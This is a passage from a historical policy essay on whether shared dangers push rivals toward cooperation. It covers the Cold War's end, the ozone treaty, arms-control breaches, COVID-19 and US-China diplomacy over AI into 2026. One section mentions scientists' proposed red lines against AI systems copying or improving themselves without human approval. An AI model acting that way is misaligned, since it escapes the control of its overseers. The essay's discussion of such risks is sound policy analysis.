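The remaining explanation is the people in charge. Gorbachev and his circle believed that the Soviet Union could not be secure as long as it frightened its rivals, which is close to what Bohr and Jervis had argued. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2005) show how he used his power over appointments to promote officials who shared his outlook, including Shevardnadze and Alexander Yakovlev. By the end of 1985 Yakovlev was proposing elections with more than one candidate. Other Politburo members had the same intelligence and economic figures, and several of them joined the coup of 1991. If this explanation is right, a dangerous technology brings peace only when leaders interpret it in a particular way, and the United States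 had no say in choosing Gorbachev.

These explanations are more compatible than their defenders sometimes allow. Economic failure made the Politburo willing to try a reformer, his ideas determined what he did, and nuclear weapons let him do it without fear of invasion. Those weapons were probably necessary for such a peaceful ending. But they had existed for forty years by then, so the claim that a dangerous technology frightened two enemies into peace is mostly wrong. The rivalry ended when the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, an outcome détente was never meant to produce.

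### The Montreal Protocol

Governments in these years did unite against one shared danger, damage to the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Chemists had warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would cause this damage, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, five days before Reagan's speech about aliens, and the Soviet Union joined the following year. They agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and in 1990 they decided to stop almost completely.

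Two things made this much easier than arms control. Chemical companies could make substitutes at an affordable price, and the largest producer, DuPont, soon announced that it would stop making CFCs. The Montreal Protocol also barred its members from buying CFCs, and later products containing them, from countries that had not joined. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, cheating alone was worth 5 and mutual restraint was worth 4. The trade penalty pushed the value of cheating alone below 4, so even countries that doubted the science had a reason to join.

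CFCs were easier to give up than nuclear weapons, because no country's army depended on them and substitutes existed. China and India still stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first, because the new chemicals would cost them more. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the richer members set up a fund to pay for the change.

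## 1992 to 2021: hopes for China and Russia, and a pandemic that did not unite rivals

In November 1991, a month before the Soviet Union dissolved, the US Senate voted 86 to 8 to spend part of the defence budget helping its old enemy secure and destroy weapons. The programme worked well, and it reflected the hopes of the time. Over the next three decades, American governments assumed that trade would make China freer, that Beijing and Moscow would keep specific promises, and that a shared danger would unite rivals.

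### Securing the Soviet arsenal

Two senators, the Democrat Sam Nunn and the Republican Richard Lugar, wrote the law. Nunn had visited Gorbachev soon after the failed coup and asked whether he had lost control of the nuclear weapons during it. Gorbachev said no, and Nunn didn't believe him. When the Soviet Union broke up, more than 3,000 long-range warheads were in newly independent Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus.

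The United States paid for safer railway wagons and storage containers, and for crews to cut up missiles, bombers and submarines. It also paid weapons scientists to do civilian research, so that they would have less reason to sell their skills. By the end of 1996 the three countries had sent all their warheads to Russia. In 1994 an American team flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of a poorly guarded factory in Kazakhstan. The programme later dismantled the anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk.

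Some of the money was wasted. The Americans spent nearly $100 million on a plant in Siberia to dispose of rocket fuel, then learned that Russia had already used the fuel to launch satellites. Critics in Congress complained that the aid freed Russian money for new weapons, which was probably partly true. Russia also never opened its military germ laboratories. But the Americans could usually watch the destruction they were paying for, so they didn't have to put much trust in Russian intentions.

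The work survived many quarrels, including the one over NATO's bombing of Serbia in 1999. Russia let the main agreement lapse in 2013, when it no longer needed the money, and ended most of the remaining cooperation on nuclear security after it seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014. The seizure also broke a 1994 promise that had helped the programme succeed, in which Russia, the United States and Britain pledged to respect Ukraine's borders if it gave up its warheads. Ukraine had weakened itself in exchange for a pledge that nobody was bound to enforce, a clear case of the commitment problem.

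### The bet on trade

On 8 March 2000 President Bill Clinton asked Congress for permanent normal trade relations with China, so that American companies would benefit when China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets and polices trade rules. Clinton (2000), in *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, called the agreement "the equivalent of a one-way street". Reagan had used the phrase to criticise détente, but Clinton was boasting, because China would halve many of its tariffs while the United States only had to keep its market as open as it already was. Clinton also expected political effects. As state factories closed, the government would no longer be everyone's employer and landlord, and people with more economic freedom would "demand a greater say". He doubted that China could censor the internet, and compared the attempt to nailing Jell-O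 to a wall.

China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. ABC Color's *China, 25 años tras su aceptación en la OMC* (2026) reports that China's economy has grown more than thirteenfold since. Its people also gained far more choice over where to work and live. But the censors succeeded, and Xi Jinping, who took over the Communist Party in 2012, jailed critics, abolished the limit on his terms as president and interned huge numbers of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Clinton had quoted a letter from Martin Lee, a Hong Kong democrat, who called the trade agreement the best long-term hope for China. In 2021 a Hong Kong court convicted Lee for his part in a peaceful march.

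The journalist James Mann had asked years earlier what would happen if China joined the world economy and stayed undemocratic (Axios' *Jim Mann details why "engagement" with China failed*, 2018). By 2018 his worry was close to official US policy. That January, the US Trade Representative said the United States had "erred in supporting China's entry into the WTO", a statement that Cato Unbound's *Perhaps No One Lost China* (2018) called remarkable. The political scientist Aaron Friedberg has argued that Washington underestimated the Communist Party's resilience and ruthlessness (reviewed in The National Interest's *Engagement With China Has Not Failed*).

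The best defence of the policy is that it had other aims. *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China* (Johnston, 2019) shows from officials' speeches that they expected Chinese society to become more liberal but did not promise that the government would. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said in 1997 that progress on human rights was "by no means inevitable". That year Clinton listed the areas in which he hoped to draw China into international arrangements, including trade, arms control, the environment and human rights. Johnston finds progress in all of them except human rights. MacroPolo's *Matters of Record* (2019) adds that China signed the treaty banning nuclear tests, tightened its controls on military exports and supported Clinton's effort to freeze North Korea's nuclear programme.

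Johnston also cites surveys in which Chinese people with more exposure to the outside world tend to be more liberal and less nationalistic. That fits the officials' prediction, though people who are already liberal may be more likely to seek such exposure.

His evidence refutes the claim that everyone in Washington expected a democratic China, but it doesn't fully clear Clinton. In his March 2000 speech, Clinton said that economic innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand". MacroPolo thinks he may have exaggerated to win over a sceptical Congress, and quotes George H. W. Bush writing in 1998 that commerce made the move to democracy "inexorable". Analysts still disagree about how sincere such claims were. In The Indian Express' *How Zhu Rongji helped China join the WTO*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society treats the talk of reform mainly as a political point, while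 the researcher Amit Kumar says Washington believed it. As with Nixon's "generation of peace", the public later judged the policy by a claim used to sell it.

Critics also have to say what they would have done instead. Johnston suggests that a China shut out of world markets might have become a poorer but more hostile nuclear power, more willing to help North Korea and Iran get nuclear weapons. Nobody can test that, but Clinton was right that European and Asian companies would have taken the business if Americans had refused it, so the United States could hardly have kept China poor on its own.

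The clearest mistake was in the terms of China's entry to the WTO. Pascal Lamy, a former head of the organization, said in November 2026 that it had been a "collective error" not to tighten the rules on industrial subsidies before China joined. He admitted that nobody had foreseen how fast China would grow. Beijing argues that Washington turned against open trade once it began to lose. *Shanghai signs deals, Washington signs sanctions* (2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, contrasts China's growing imports with American tariffs.

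A government that made concessions only because it expected trade to change China's politics was naive, and it could not have discovered its mistake for a decade or more. Kissinger, by contrast, had negotiated with Brezhnev without expecting him to allow free elections.

### Two promises from September 2015

Xi visited Washington in September 2015 and made two promises that outsiders could check much sooner. In the first, he and President Barack Obama pledged that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", according to SC Media's *China cyber incursions drop, but more focused, report*. The pledge covered theft meant to help a country's companies, but not ordinary spying, which both governments intended to continue. Obama had some leverage because American prosecutors had charged five Chinese army hackers in May 2014 and his officials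 were preparing sanctions before the visit.

Reported break-ins fell sharply. The American security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, FireEye counted 60 to 70 compromised networks a month in 2014 and fewer than ten since the autumn of 2015. In the Reuters article *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), security executives and government advisers said Beijing appeared to be keeping its word.

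But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) lists several other possible causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the army, which put its hackers under central control, and embarrassing public reports about them in 2013. In MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*, John Carlin, who had led the Justice Department's work on economic espionage, pointed to the 2014 charges. These explanations overlap, since the threat of sanctions may have produced both the pledge and some of the restraint.

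The figures also count only the break-ins that FireEye noticed. If hackers broke in half as often and analysts caught a fifth as large a share of the break-ins, the count would fall by 90 percent. A break-in at an American chip company might be commercial theft, which the pledge forbade, or military spying, which it did not. FireEye reported several break-ins at technology companies after the pledge.

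In November 2018 the US Trade Representative found that Chinese theft from American companies' networks had continued. A senior official at the National Security Agency said the same month that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. In December prosecutors charged two men, alleging that they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security to break into companies that manage other firms' computers. Beijing denied it. Many analysts think the hacking had moved from the army to the ministry, whose hackers were better at hiding. Most likely, American pressure reduced the theft for two or three years and the pledge formalised a decline that had already begun. The pledge had no procedure for settling whether either side had broken it.

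Xi's second promise was about the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, which China, Vietnam, the Philippines and others claim. China had been dredging sand onto reefs there to make artificial islands. Beside Obama at the White House, Xi said China did "not intend to pursue militarization" of the islands. By the end of 2016 satellite photographs showed anti-aircraft guns and hangars for fighters there, and in 2018 American officials reported anti-ship missiles.

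Chinese officials replied that defending one's own territory isn't militarisation and that American naval patrols had caused the trouble. The defence ministry compared the guns to a slingshot that a householder readies when someone threatens him at his front door. Xi had stated an intention without defining "militarisation", much as the Soviet Union had once declined to accept the American definition of a "heavy" missile. His statement is therefore a poor example of a broken agreement, but a good reason to concede little in return for such statements. Obama seems to have conceded almost nothing, so the damage was mostly to Xi's credibility.

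### Broken promises on all sides

Chinese and Russian officials have their own complaints. In a 1982 joint statement with China, the United States said it intended to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 fighter aircraft to Taiwan, and large sales have continued. American officials answer that the reduction depended on China using only peaceful means towards Taiwan. China and Russia also joined the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018, even though international inspectors reported that Iran was complying.

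Russia's main complaint is the American exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. President George W. Bush announced it in December 2001 because he wanted defences against countries such as North Korea. The exit was legal, since he gave the six months' notice that the treaty required. But the treaty had reassured Moscow that no American shield would neutralise its nuclear deterrent, and the day after the exit took effect, Russia abandoned a treaty on multiple warheads that had not yet come into force. When President Vladimir Putin unveiled new weapons in 2018, including a glider designed to evade missile defences, he said they were a response to Bush's decision. He may have wanted them anyway, but the exit gave him a justification.

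Russia secretly broke the INF Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev had signed in 1987. The treaty allowed tests of a longer-range missile from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. According to American intelligence, Russia used this exception to test a new cruise missile well beyond the treaty's 500-kilometre limit, then fired the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Each test could pass as legal, but together they let Russia develop a banned weapon. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the Americans had to work this out from intelligence.

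In 2014 Washington publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty. Russia denied it for years, and in January 2019 it displayed the missile's launch canister and claimed the missile had a range of 480 kilometres. It also complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. Trump's government announced its withdrawal in February 2019, with NATO's support, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile from a launcher of the same family as those in Romania. American officials said the test launcher was set up differently from those in Romania, but the test made the Russian complaint look more plausible.

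The United States also withdrew because China had never joined the treaty and had built hundreds of the missiles it banned. Detecting Russia's breach had been easier than getting Russia to end it. Moscow had dismantled the radar at Krasnoyarsk because Gorbachev badly wanted the next treaty, but Putin did not want one enough to end the new breach.

Dodge and Hochberg conclude that agreements restrain only the side whose laws make it comply. New START, the last treaty limiting long-range nuclear forces, is a partial counterexample. Signed in 2010, it allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each, on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. Joe Biden and Putin extended the treaty for five years in 2021, which members of the House Armed Services Committee called "naive". In 2023 Putin suspended Russia's part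 in it over American support for Ukraine, and Russia stopped sharing data. Yet according to *The Aftermath* (2026), by the Federation of American Scientists, the State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, though it thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit during parts of 2024. The extension was worthwhile because the limits largely held, even without inspectors.

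The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep its limits for another year without verification. According to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, Trump said this sounded like a good idea but never formally replied. Russia's foreign minister said that month that his country would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Trump publicly called the treaty "badly negotiated" and said it was being grossly violated (DW (2026)), although his own State Department's reports hardly support that claim. *Life after New START* (2026) gives a deeper reason for his failure to reply. American experts and politicians had largely agreed to expand the arsenal, partly because China was expanding its own and partly because they expected to win an arms race, as their predecessors had expected in 1946.

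For the first time since 1972, no treaty caps American and Russian long-range forces. The two countries still follow many Cold War arrangements for avoiding accidents, such as warning each other of missile launches. *From declaration to feasibility* (European Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) points out that China has hardly any of these with the United States, in discussing the declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin signed in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The declaration promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to speak of starting formal talks (Kommersant, *Рябков*, 2026). A week later a Kremlin aide said that no three-way consultations were planned (Bashinform, *Ушаков*, 2026). China says the two larger nuclear powers must cut first.

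### COVID-19

The virus that appeared in Wuhan at the end of 2019 was more like the alien invasion Reagan had imagined as a common threat than nuclear weapons had been, because no government relied on it for defence. Rivals had also cooperated against disease before. The United States and the Soviet Union both supplied the campaign that eradicated smallpox in the 1970s, and Chinese and American teams worked alongside each other against Ebola in West Africa in 2014.

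The rivals did cooperate in some ways. A Shanghai laboratory under Zhang Yongzhen sequenced the virus's genome, and a colleague in Sydney put the sequence online on 11 January 2020. American scientists used it to design a vaccine within days. Trump praised China's transparency that month, and his State Department helped fly nearly 18 tons of donated supplies to Wuhan. In the spring, masks arrived in the United States from China, a Russian military aircraft brought medical equipment to New York, and the Americans sent ventilators to Moscow.

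The most useful of these acts was unofficial. Chinese authorities had told laboratories not to publish, and the day after the sequence appeared they closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification". Police in Wuhan had already reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues. Officials did not confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January, when millions were already travelling for the Lunar New Year. The United States was also less able to find out what was happening because it had cut its disease-control staff in Beijing from about 47 to 14 since 2017. In February, Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus was deadlier than flu, while playing it down in public.

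Blame soon replaced praise. In March a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan, and Trump began calling it "the Chinese virus". Foreign ministers of the G7, a group of rich democracies, failed to agree on a joint statement because the Americans insisted on calling it the "Wuhan virus". The UN Security Council took until July to call for a worldwide ceasefire, largely because the United States and China disagreed about whether to mention the World Health Organization (WHO). Trump, who accused the WHO of deferring to China, gave notice that month that the United States would leave it.

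The harm was also very unequal, and each government could see political advantage in the other's failure. By the end of 2021 China had reported fewer than 5,000 deaths and the United States more than 800,000. The Chinese figure was probably too low, but China had clearly contained the virus far better until then. Its leaders presented this as proof that their system was superior, while American politicians facing an election had a strong incentive to talk about where the virus came from.

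Countries raced to develop vaccines. Russia approved one in August 2020, before large trials, and named it after Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that reached orbit before any American one. American prosecutors accused Chinese hackers of probing vaccine companies, and the United States, Britain and Canada accused Russian hackers of doing the same. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had run a secret social media campaign to make Filipinos distrust China's vaccine when few other vaccines were available there. COVAX, an international vaccine-sharing scheme that the United States at first refused to join, aimed to deliver two billion doses in 2021 but reached its first billion only in January 2022.

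Different leaders might have done better, though we can't tell from a single case how much better. But Biden returned the United States to the WHO on his first day, in January 2021, and relations with China barely improved. WHO investigators then in Wuhan asked for the raw records of 174 early patients, and Chinese officials refused to hand them over.

The trust game from the first section suggests a less personal explanation. By the spring of 2020 the virus was everywhere, and neither government could undo that through restraint. That left a contest over blame, masks and vaccines. Working together could still bring gains, such as spotting new variants sooner, but they would come slowly and go to everybody.

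Nunn and Lugar dealt with a danger before it did any harm, so the Russians could accept American help without admitting responsibility for a disaster. For the Chinese government, answering any question about Wuhan seemed to require such an admission. Nunn and Lugar also knew roughly where the warheads were, the Russian officers guarding them wanted help, and the United States had money that Russia needed. But Russia was too weak in 1992 to be much of a rival, so the programme doesn't show that equals would do the same.

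## 2017 to 2024: AI becomes a matter between Washington and Beijing

In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the top-ranked Go player, Ke Jie, at a match in eastern China. Two months later the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's leader in AI by 2030. China was to draw level with the most advanced countries by 2020 and make a major breakthrough in basic theory by 2025, according to China Justice Observer's *Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017). The plan itself, *A Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (China's State Council, 2017), lists a "first-mover advantage" among its aims.

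Many Americans took this as the start of a race, although the Obama administration had published its own AI research strategy in October 2016. Chinese technology companies had also invested heavily in AI well before their government set any targets, as Triolo and Goodrich point out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018).

On 1 September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian pupils that whoever led in AI would be "the ruler of the world". People still quote the remark as proof that the great powers are racing for domination, but they usually leave out the other half of the speech. According to the Associated Press' *Putin* (2017), he also said that it would be very undesirable for anybody to win a monopoly, and promised that Russia would share its know-how. Russia had much less to share than the United States or China, so the promise committed it to little.

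The United States and China may not be racing toward the same goal. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the China specialist Scott Kennedy says that American companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence first, while China sees several races and concentrates on getting AI into factories, robots and the rest of its economy. If he is right, Americans who speed up because they fear China will get there first risk creating needless hostility. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says people in the American AI world find this account of China so hard to believe that some suspect it has a secret programme. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, thinks China is behind out of necessity, not by choice. Kennedy and Remler could both be right, because a shortage of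 chips would give China good reason to concentrate on applying AI, and it might change its mind if it got more of them.

### The chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the machines for making them. Developers need thousands of these chips to train a frontier model, and the United States and its allies dominate the hardest stages of making them.

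The stated purpose was to keep the technology out of Chinese weapons, military supercomputers and surveillance. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the approach a "small yard, high fence", meaning tight protection for a few technologies. He insisted it affected only a very small fraction of trade (White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024)). But three weeks before the controls, he had said in a speech that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, a much broader aim.

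The Japan Times (2023) reported that some officials at the Pentagon and the National Security Council also thought of the chip controls as arms control. They reasoned that if the Chinese army couldn't get the chips, it might be slower to build weapons that relied on AI, and governments would have time to agree on rules for them. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed using a chip-based lead in AI to bargain with China from a position of strength.

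Beijing saw the controls as an attempt to keep China down. When Xi met Biden in Lima in November 2024, he listed China's right to development among four red lines, which also included Taiwan, and said that a major country should not build small yards with high fences. He also accused unnamed countries of using national security as a pretext for containment (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024)). Xi's complaint was self-interested, but Sullivan's phrase about the largest possible lead gave him reasonable grounds for it.

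In the earlier trust game, one policy can push the two sides in opposite directions. A lead in chips protects the United States if it shows restraint and China cheats, much as inspectors did in that example, so Washington needs less confidence in China to hold back. But mutual restraint now means that China agrees to stay behind. If that lowers the value of mutual restraint to China from 4 to 2.5, while racing alone is still worth 3, China does better by racing whatever the United States does. The controls therefore gave the two sides more time to reach an agreement but made China less likely to want one. Washington could have reduced this conflict by saying which controls it would lift in exchange for which Chinese commitments, but it treated the controls as non-negotiable.

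### What Kissinger and Allison took from the nuclear case

In October 2023 Henry Kissinger, then 100, and the political scientist Graham Allison published *The Path to AI Arms Control* in *Foreign Affairs*. They argued that the United States and the Soviet Union had found "islands of shared interests" even while racing to build nuclear weapons. Both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Each also had reason to worry about a theft or an unauthorised launch in the other's country, and so to discuss how to prevent one. Kissinger and Allison thought the United States and China had a similar but brief opportunity, because only those two could train the most advanced models.

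Kissinger and Allison dismissed more radical ideas. Elon Musk had called for a six-month pause, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for an end to AI development and the psychologist Gary Marcus for a global authority. Kissinger and Allison thought these ideas were repeats of nuclear proposals that had failed because they required great powers to give up sovereignty. They wrote that no great power had ever forgone a technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. That is slightly overstated, because both superpowers gave up nationwide missile defences in 1972, although each could monitor the other by satellite.

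The essay also listed three ways in which AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons. Companies lead its development, there is little for a rival to count, and it moves too fast for decades of negotiation. Kissinger had been gloomier about the second problem in 2019, when he said that the other side's ignorance would be one of a country's best weapons (MIT Technology Review's *AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger* (2019)). The two men therefore proposed a modest first step, a private meeting at which Biden and Xi would tell each other how they judged the risks, what they were doing to prevent catastrophic uses at home, and how they kept their companies from exporting the risks. A group of scientists from both countries would advise them, and an agency like the IAEA might come later.

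The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* raises the best objection, that Washington was asking Beijing to help stop the spread of dangerous AI while trying to keep that technology from China. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let both superpowers keep their arsenals and required non-nuclear members to forgo nuclear weapons. The chip controls treated China less like the Soviet Union than like West Germany, which joined the treaty as a non-nuclear member.

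### Bletchley and the scientists

Less than three weeks after the essay appeared, the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States and China were among 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023. They agreed that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) quotes the declaration's description of many of the risks as "inherently international in nature". The declaration was not binding. On the second day a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies on testing new models before release. Britain had faced some criticism at home for inviting China at all, and the result was a compromise in which China joined the statement on risks but not the agreement on testing.

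Chinese and Western scientists had begun to go further in private. In October 2023 a group including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, met at Ditchley Park in England. When they met again in Beijing the following March, they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping people build weapons of mass destruction. Former officials and policy experts were also holding unofficial talks. Xiaomeng Lu, a consultant who took part, told Magnier in *Nuclear weapons and poison pills* that both sides seemed engaged and were trying to define an autonomous weapon and what it means to keep a human in the loop.

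These meetings showed that some of China's most senior computer scientists feared losing control of AI, as their Western colleagues did. They were weaker evidence of the Chinese government's views, since it could allow such talks without accepting their conclusions. The meetings produced a statement, whereas the American scientists who set up earthquake monitors in the Soviet Union in 1986 had brought home measurements.

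### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023 and agreed to start official talks on AI. The first session took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Neither government expected much. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reported no decisions or joint statement from the session.

The published summaries suggest why. The Americans "raised concerns over the misuse of AI", including by China (White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024)). The Chinese expressed a "stern stance" on American restrictions and wanted the United Nations to lead on AI rules, according to the translation by Geopolitechs. The American delegation included officials from the Commerce Department, which runs the chip export controls, and six days before the talks members of Congress had introduced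 a bill to limit exports of AI systems too.

Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Sullivan thinks this was because Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap" and didn't expect extremely powerful AI as soon as Americans did. Remler is less sure the indifference was real. The newspaper adds that China has won concessions in past negotiations with Washington by claiming to be behind.

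If Sullivan is right, the two delegations judged the danger differently, and the side that thought it smaller had little reason to hold back. If Remler's doubts are justified, the Chinese officials were playing down a danger they understood, perhaps as a bargaining tactic. China's domestic measures were better evidence of what its officials believed than anything they said in Geneva, but these measures were ambiguous. From August 2023 China required companies to pass a security review before offering chatbots to the public, which was stricter than anything in the United States. But the reviews concentrated on politically unacceptable answers, which showed that the party feared losing control of what people read, a different danger.

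### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Sullivan announced in June 2023 that the United States would seek a worldwide agreement that AI would never authorise the use of nuclear weapons without human involvement (Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*). Newspapers expected Biden and Xi to agree on something like it at Woodside, but the two leaders did not. The United States had included such a promise in its draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, but removed it by November because it was putting other countries off.

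China was reluctant to promise human control of nuclear weapons, although Chinese nuclear experts largely supported the principle. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* suggests that China was less willing because the United States had already made the promise on its own in 2022. Washington would have conceded nothing new, and people tend to value a proposal less when a rival makes it. In September 2024 about 60 of the 100 countries at a summit in Seoul endorsed human control of nuclear weapons, and China again declined, as GZERO Media reported. Tong Zhao, a nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment, gave several possible reasons in APLN's *Why US-China Rivalry ‘Impedes’ Global Efforts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. China might have wanted to protest against the chip controls, and might have feared that the promise would bring demands to open up its nuclear command system. Russia opposed the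 idea, and the Seoul document contained other commitments on military AI that China didn't want to make.

The two presidents finally reached an agreement in Lima on 16 November 2024, recorded only as matching sentences in each government's own account of the meeting. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the leaders agreed that there must be "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That sentence doesn't mention AI, although the paragraph it appears in is about AI. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) adds the words "instead of AI". The American account also included a line that both countries should develop military AI prudently. China's main account left this out, but a foreign ministry spokesperson included it in a second account a few hours later.

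Sullivan wrote in Mint that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, partly because talks with Washington on this subject would separate Beijing from Moscow. The bilateral sentence was still easier for China to accept than the Seoul document, because it included no other commitments and no American ally was the host.

The statement doesn't define human control, and neither government has any way to check the other's command system. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* describes how Chinese analysts have discussed using AI to sort early-warning data and suggest responses to commanders, both of which the statement allows. The Pentagon thinks China is building sensors that would let it launch missiles on warning of an attack, before any warhead lands. If the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, and the chance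 of a false alarm is one in ten thousand, any alarm is about a hundred times more likely to be false than true. A commander with other evidence and time to look at it can work that out, but one who has ten minutes and sees only what the system has selected may make the decision in name only.

The Lima statement is a poor test of whether a shared danger can change what rivals do. Sullivan said the same day that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI, so neither country had to stop doing anything. The danger was not really new either. Accidental nuclear war had worried both superpowers since at least 1962, and the two presidents extended that fear to AI. They agreed on nothing specific about losing control of AI, a concern the Chinese side had dismissed in Geneva.

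But if the promise had required no concession, China would presumably have made it at Woodside or in Seoul. It gave up a small bargaining chip and accepted some distance from Russia. However, a government planning to automate its launch decisions would have made the same concessions as one that wasn't. By the test for costly signals, Xi's agreement showed that he was willing to do some business with Washington on AI, but it showed almost nothing about what his missile forces would do. That willingness still mattered, because China had turned down a further meeting on arms control, and RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* cites estimates that China's arsenal had grown from 350 warheads in 2021 to about 500.

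Biden had two months left in office. When a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Donald Trump would continue the agreement, he answered, "No, obviously not." Sullivan urged Trump's advisers to continue the talks on AI, but they weren't very interested. Washington and Beijing held no more formal talks on AI's risks until 2026.

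## 2025 to mid-2026: would AI be a common enemy?

In February 2025 Vice-President J. D. Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In July President Trump said that America had started the AI race and would win it. Yet from 2025 to mid-2026 a varied group of writers, including some China hawks, argued that AI would push America and China together. They thought AI could become a common enemy, as Reagan had imagined aliens might.

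### From smart hips to cyberweapons

Thomas Friedman, a columnist for The New York Times, made the broadest case in *The one danger that should unite the US and China* (2025), which he worked out with Craig Mundie, a former head of research at Microsoft. Friedman expects AI to spread into every product, from cars to pacemakers, and to collect data there. Every import would then raise the worry that American officials have about TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app that Trump tried to ban or force into American hands in 2020. Friedman imagines breaking his hip and learning that the best replacement is a Chinese one that studies how he moves. He would refuse it unless the two governments had agreed on ethical rules for all such devices. Without that trust, he jokes, America will sell China only soybeans and buy only soy sauce.

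Mundie proposes a "trust adjudicator", software inside every AI system that would check each action beforehand. It would apply each country's written laws first, and then widely shared moral ideas such as honesty. Mundie and his colleagues have tried using 200 fables from two countries to teach a model such ideas. American and Chinese working groups would settle the technical, legal and diplomatic details, and countries that refused the rules could not trade AI products with those that accepted them. Friedman admits that all this may be impossible.

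The adjudicator doesn't remove the original suspicion. Anyone who thinks a Chinese company might hide something in an artificial hip will think it might hide something in the adjudicator too. The laws it would enforce are also a problem. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes Chinese rules that require any model offered to the public to reflect "core socialist values", and an adjudicator that enforced local law would have to enforce that. Governments can also respond to distrust more easily by banning the product. Bans would make both countries poorer, as Friedman says, but either government can impose one without trusting anybody, just as the hunter in Rousseau's story can catch the rabbit alone.

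*Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026), by two philosophers at the University of Hong Kong, also compares the rivalry to a stag hunt. One reason it gives is that many people can use the same model without using it up, as they already do with the free models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This is a good reason to expect gains from trade and shared research, but it matters much less for security, where an advantage is valuable because the other side lacks it. People who see AI as a race think a country gains more by racing while its rival holds back than it would if both held back, and the fact that models can be shared doesn't show that they are wrong.

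Friedman and Mundie had a stronger case by April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, including one that was 27 years old. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software. In The New York Times' *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe* (2026), Friedman again quoted Mundie, who pointed out that the United States and China already deter each other from the worst cyberattacks, since each could turn off the other's electricity. That threat would not deter a small gang with a model like Mythos Preview, because the gang has no power grid to lose. Nixon and Mao cooperated because they had a common problem, the Soviet Union, and Mundie thinks these tools are the new common problem.

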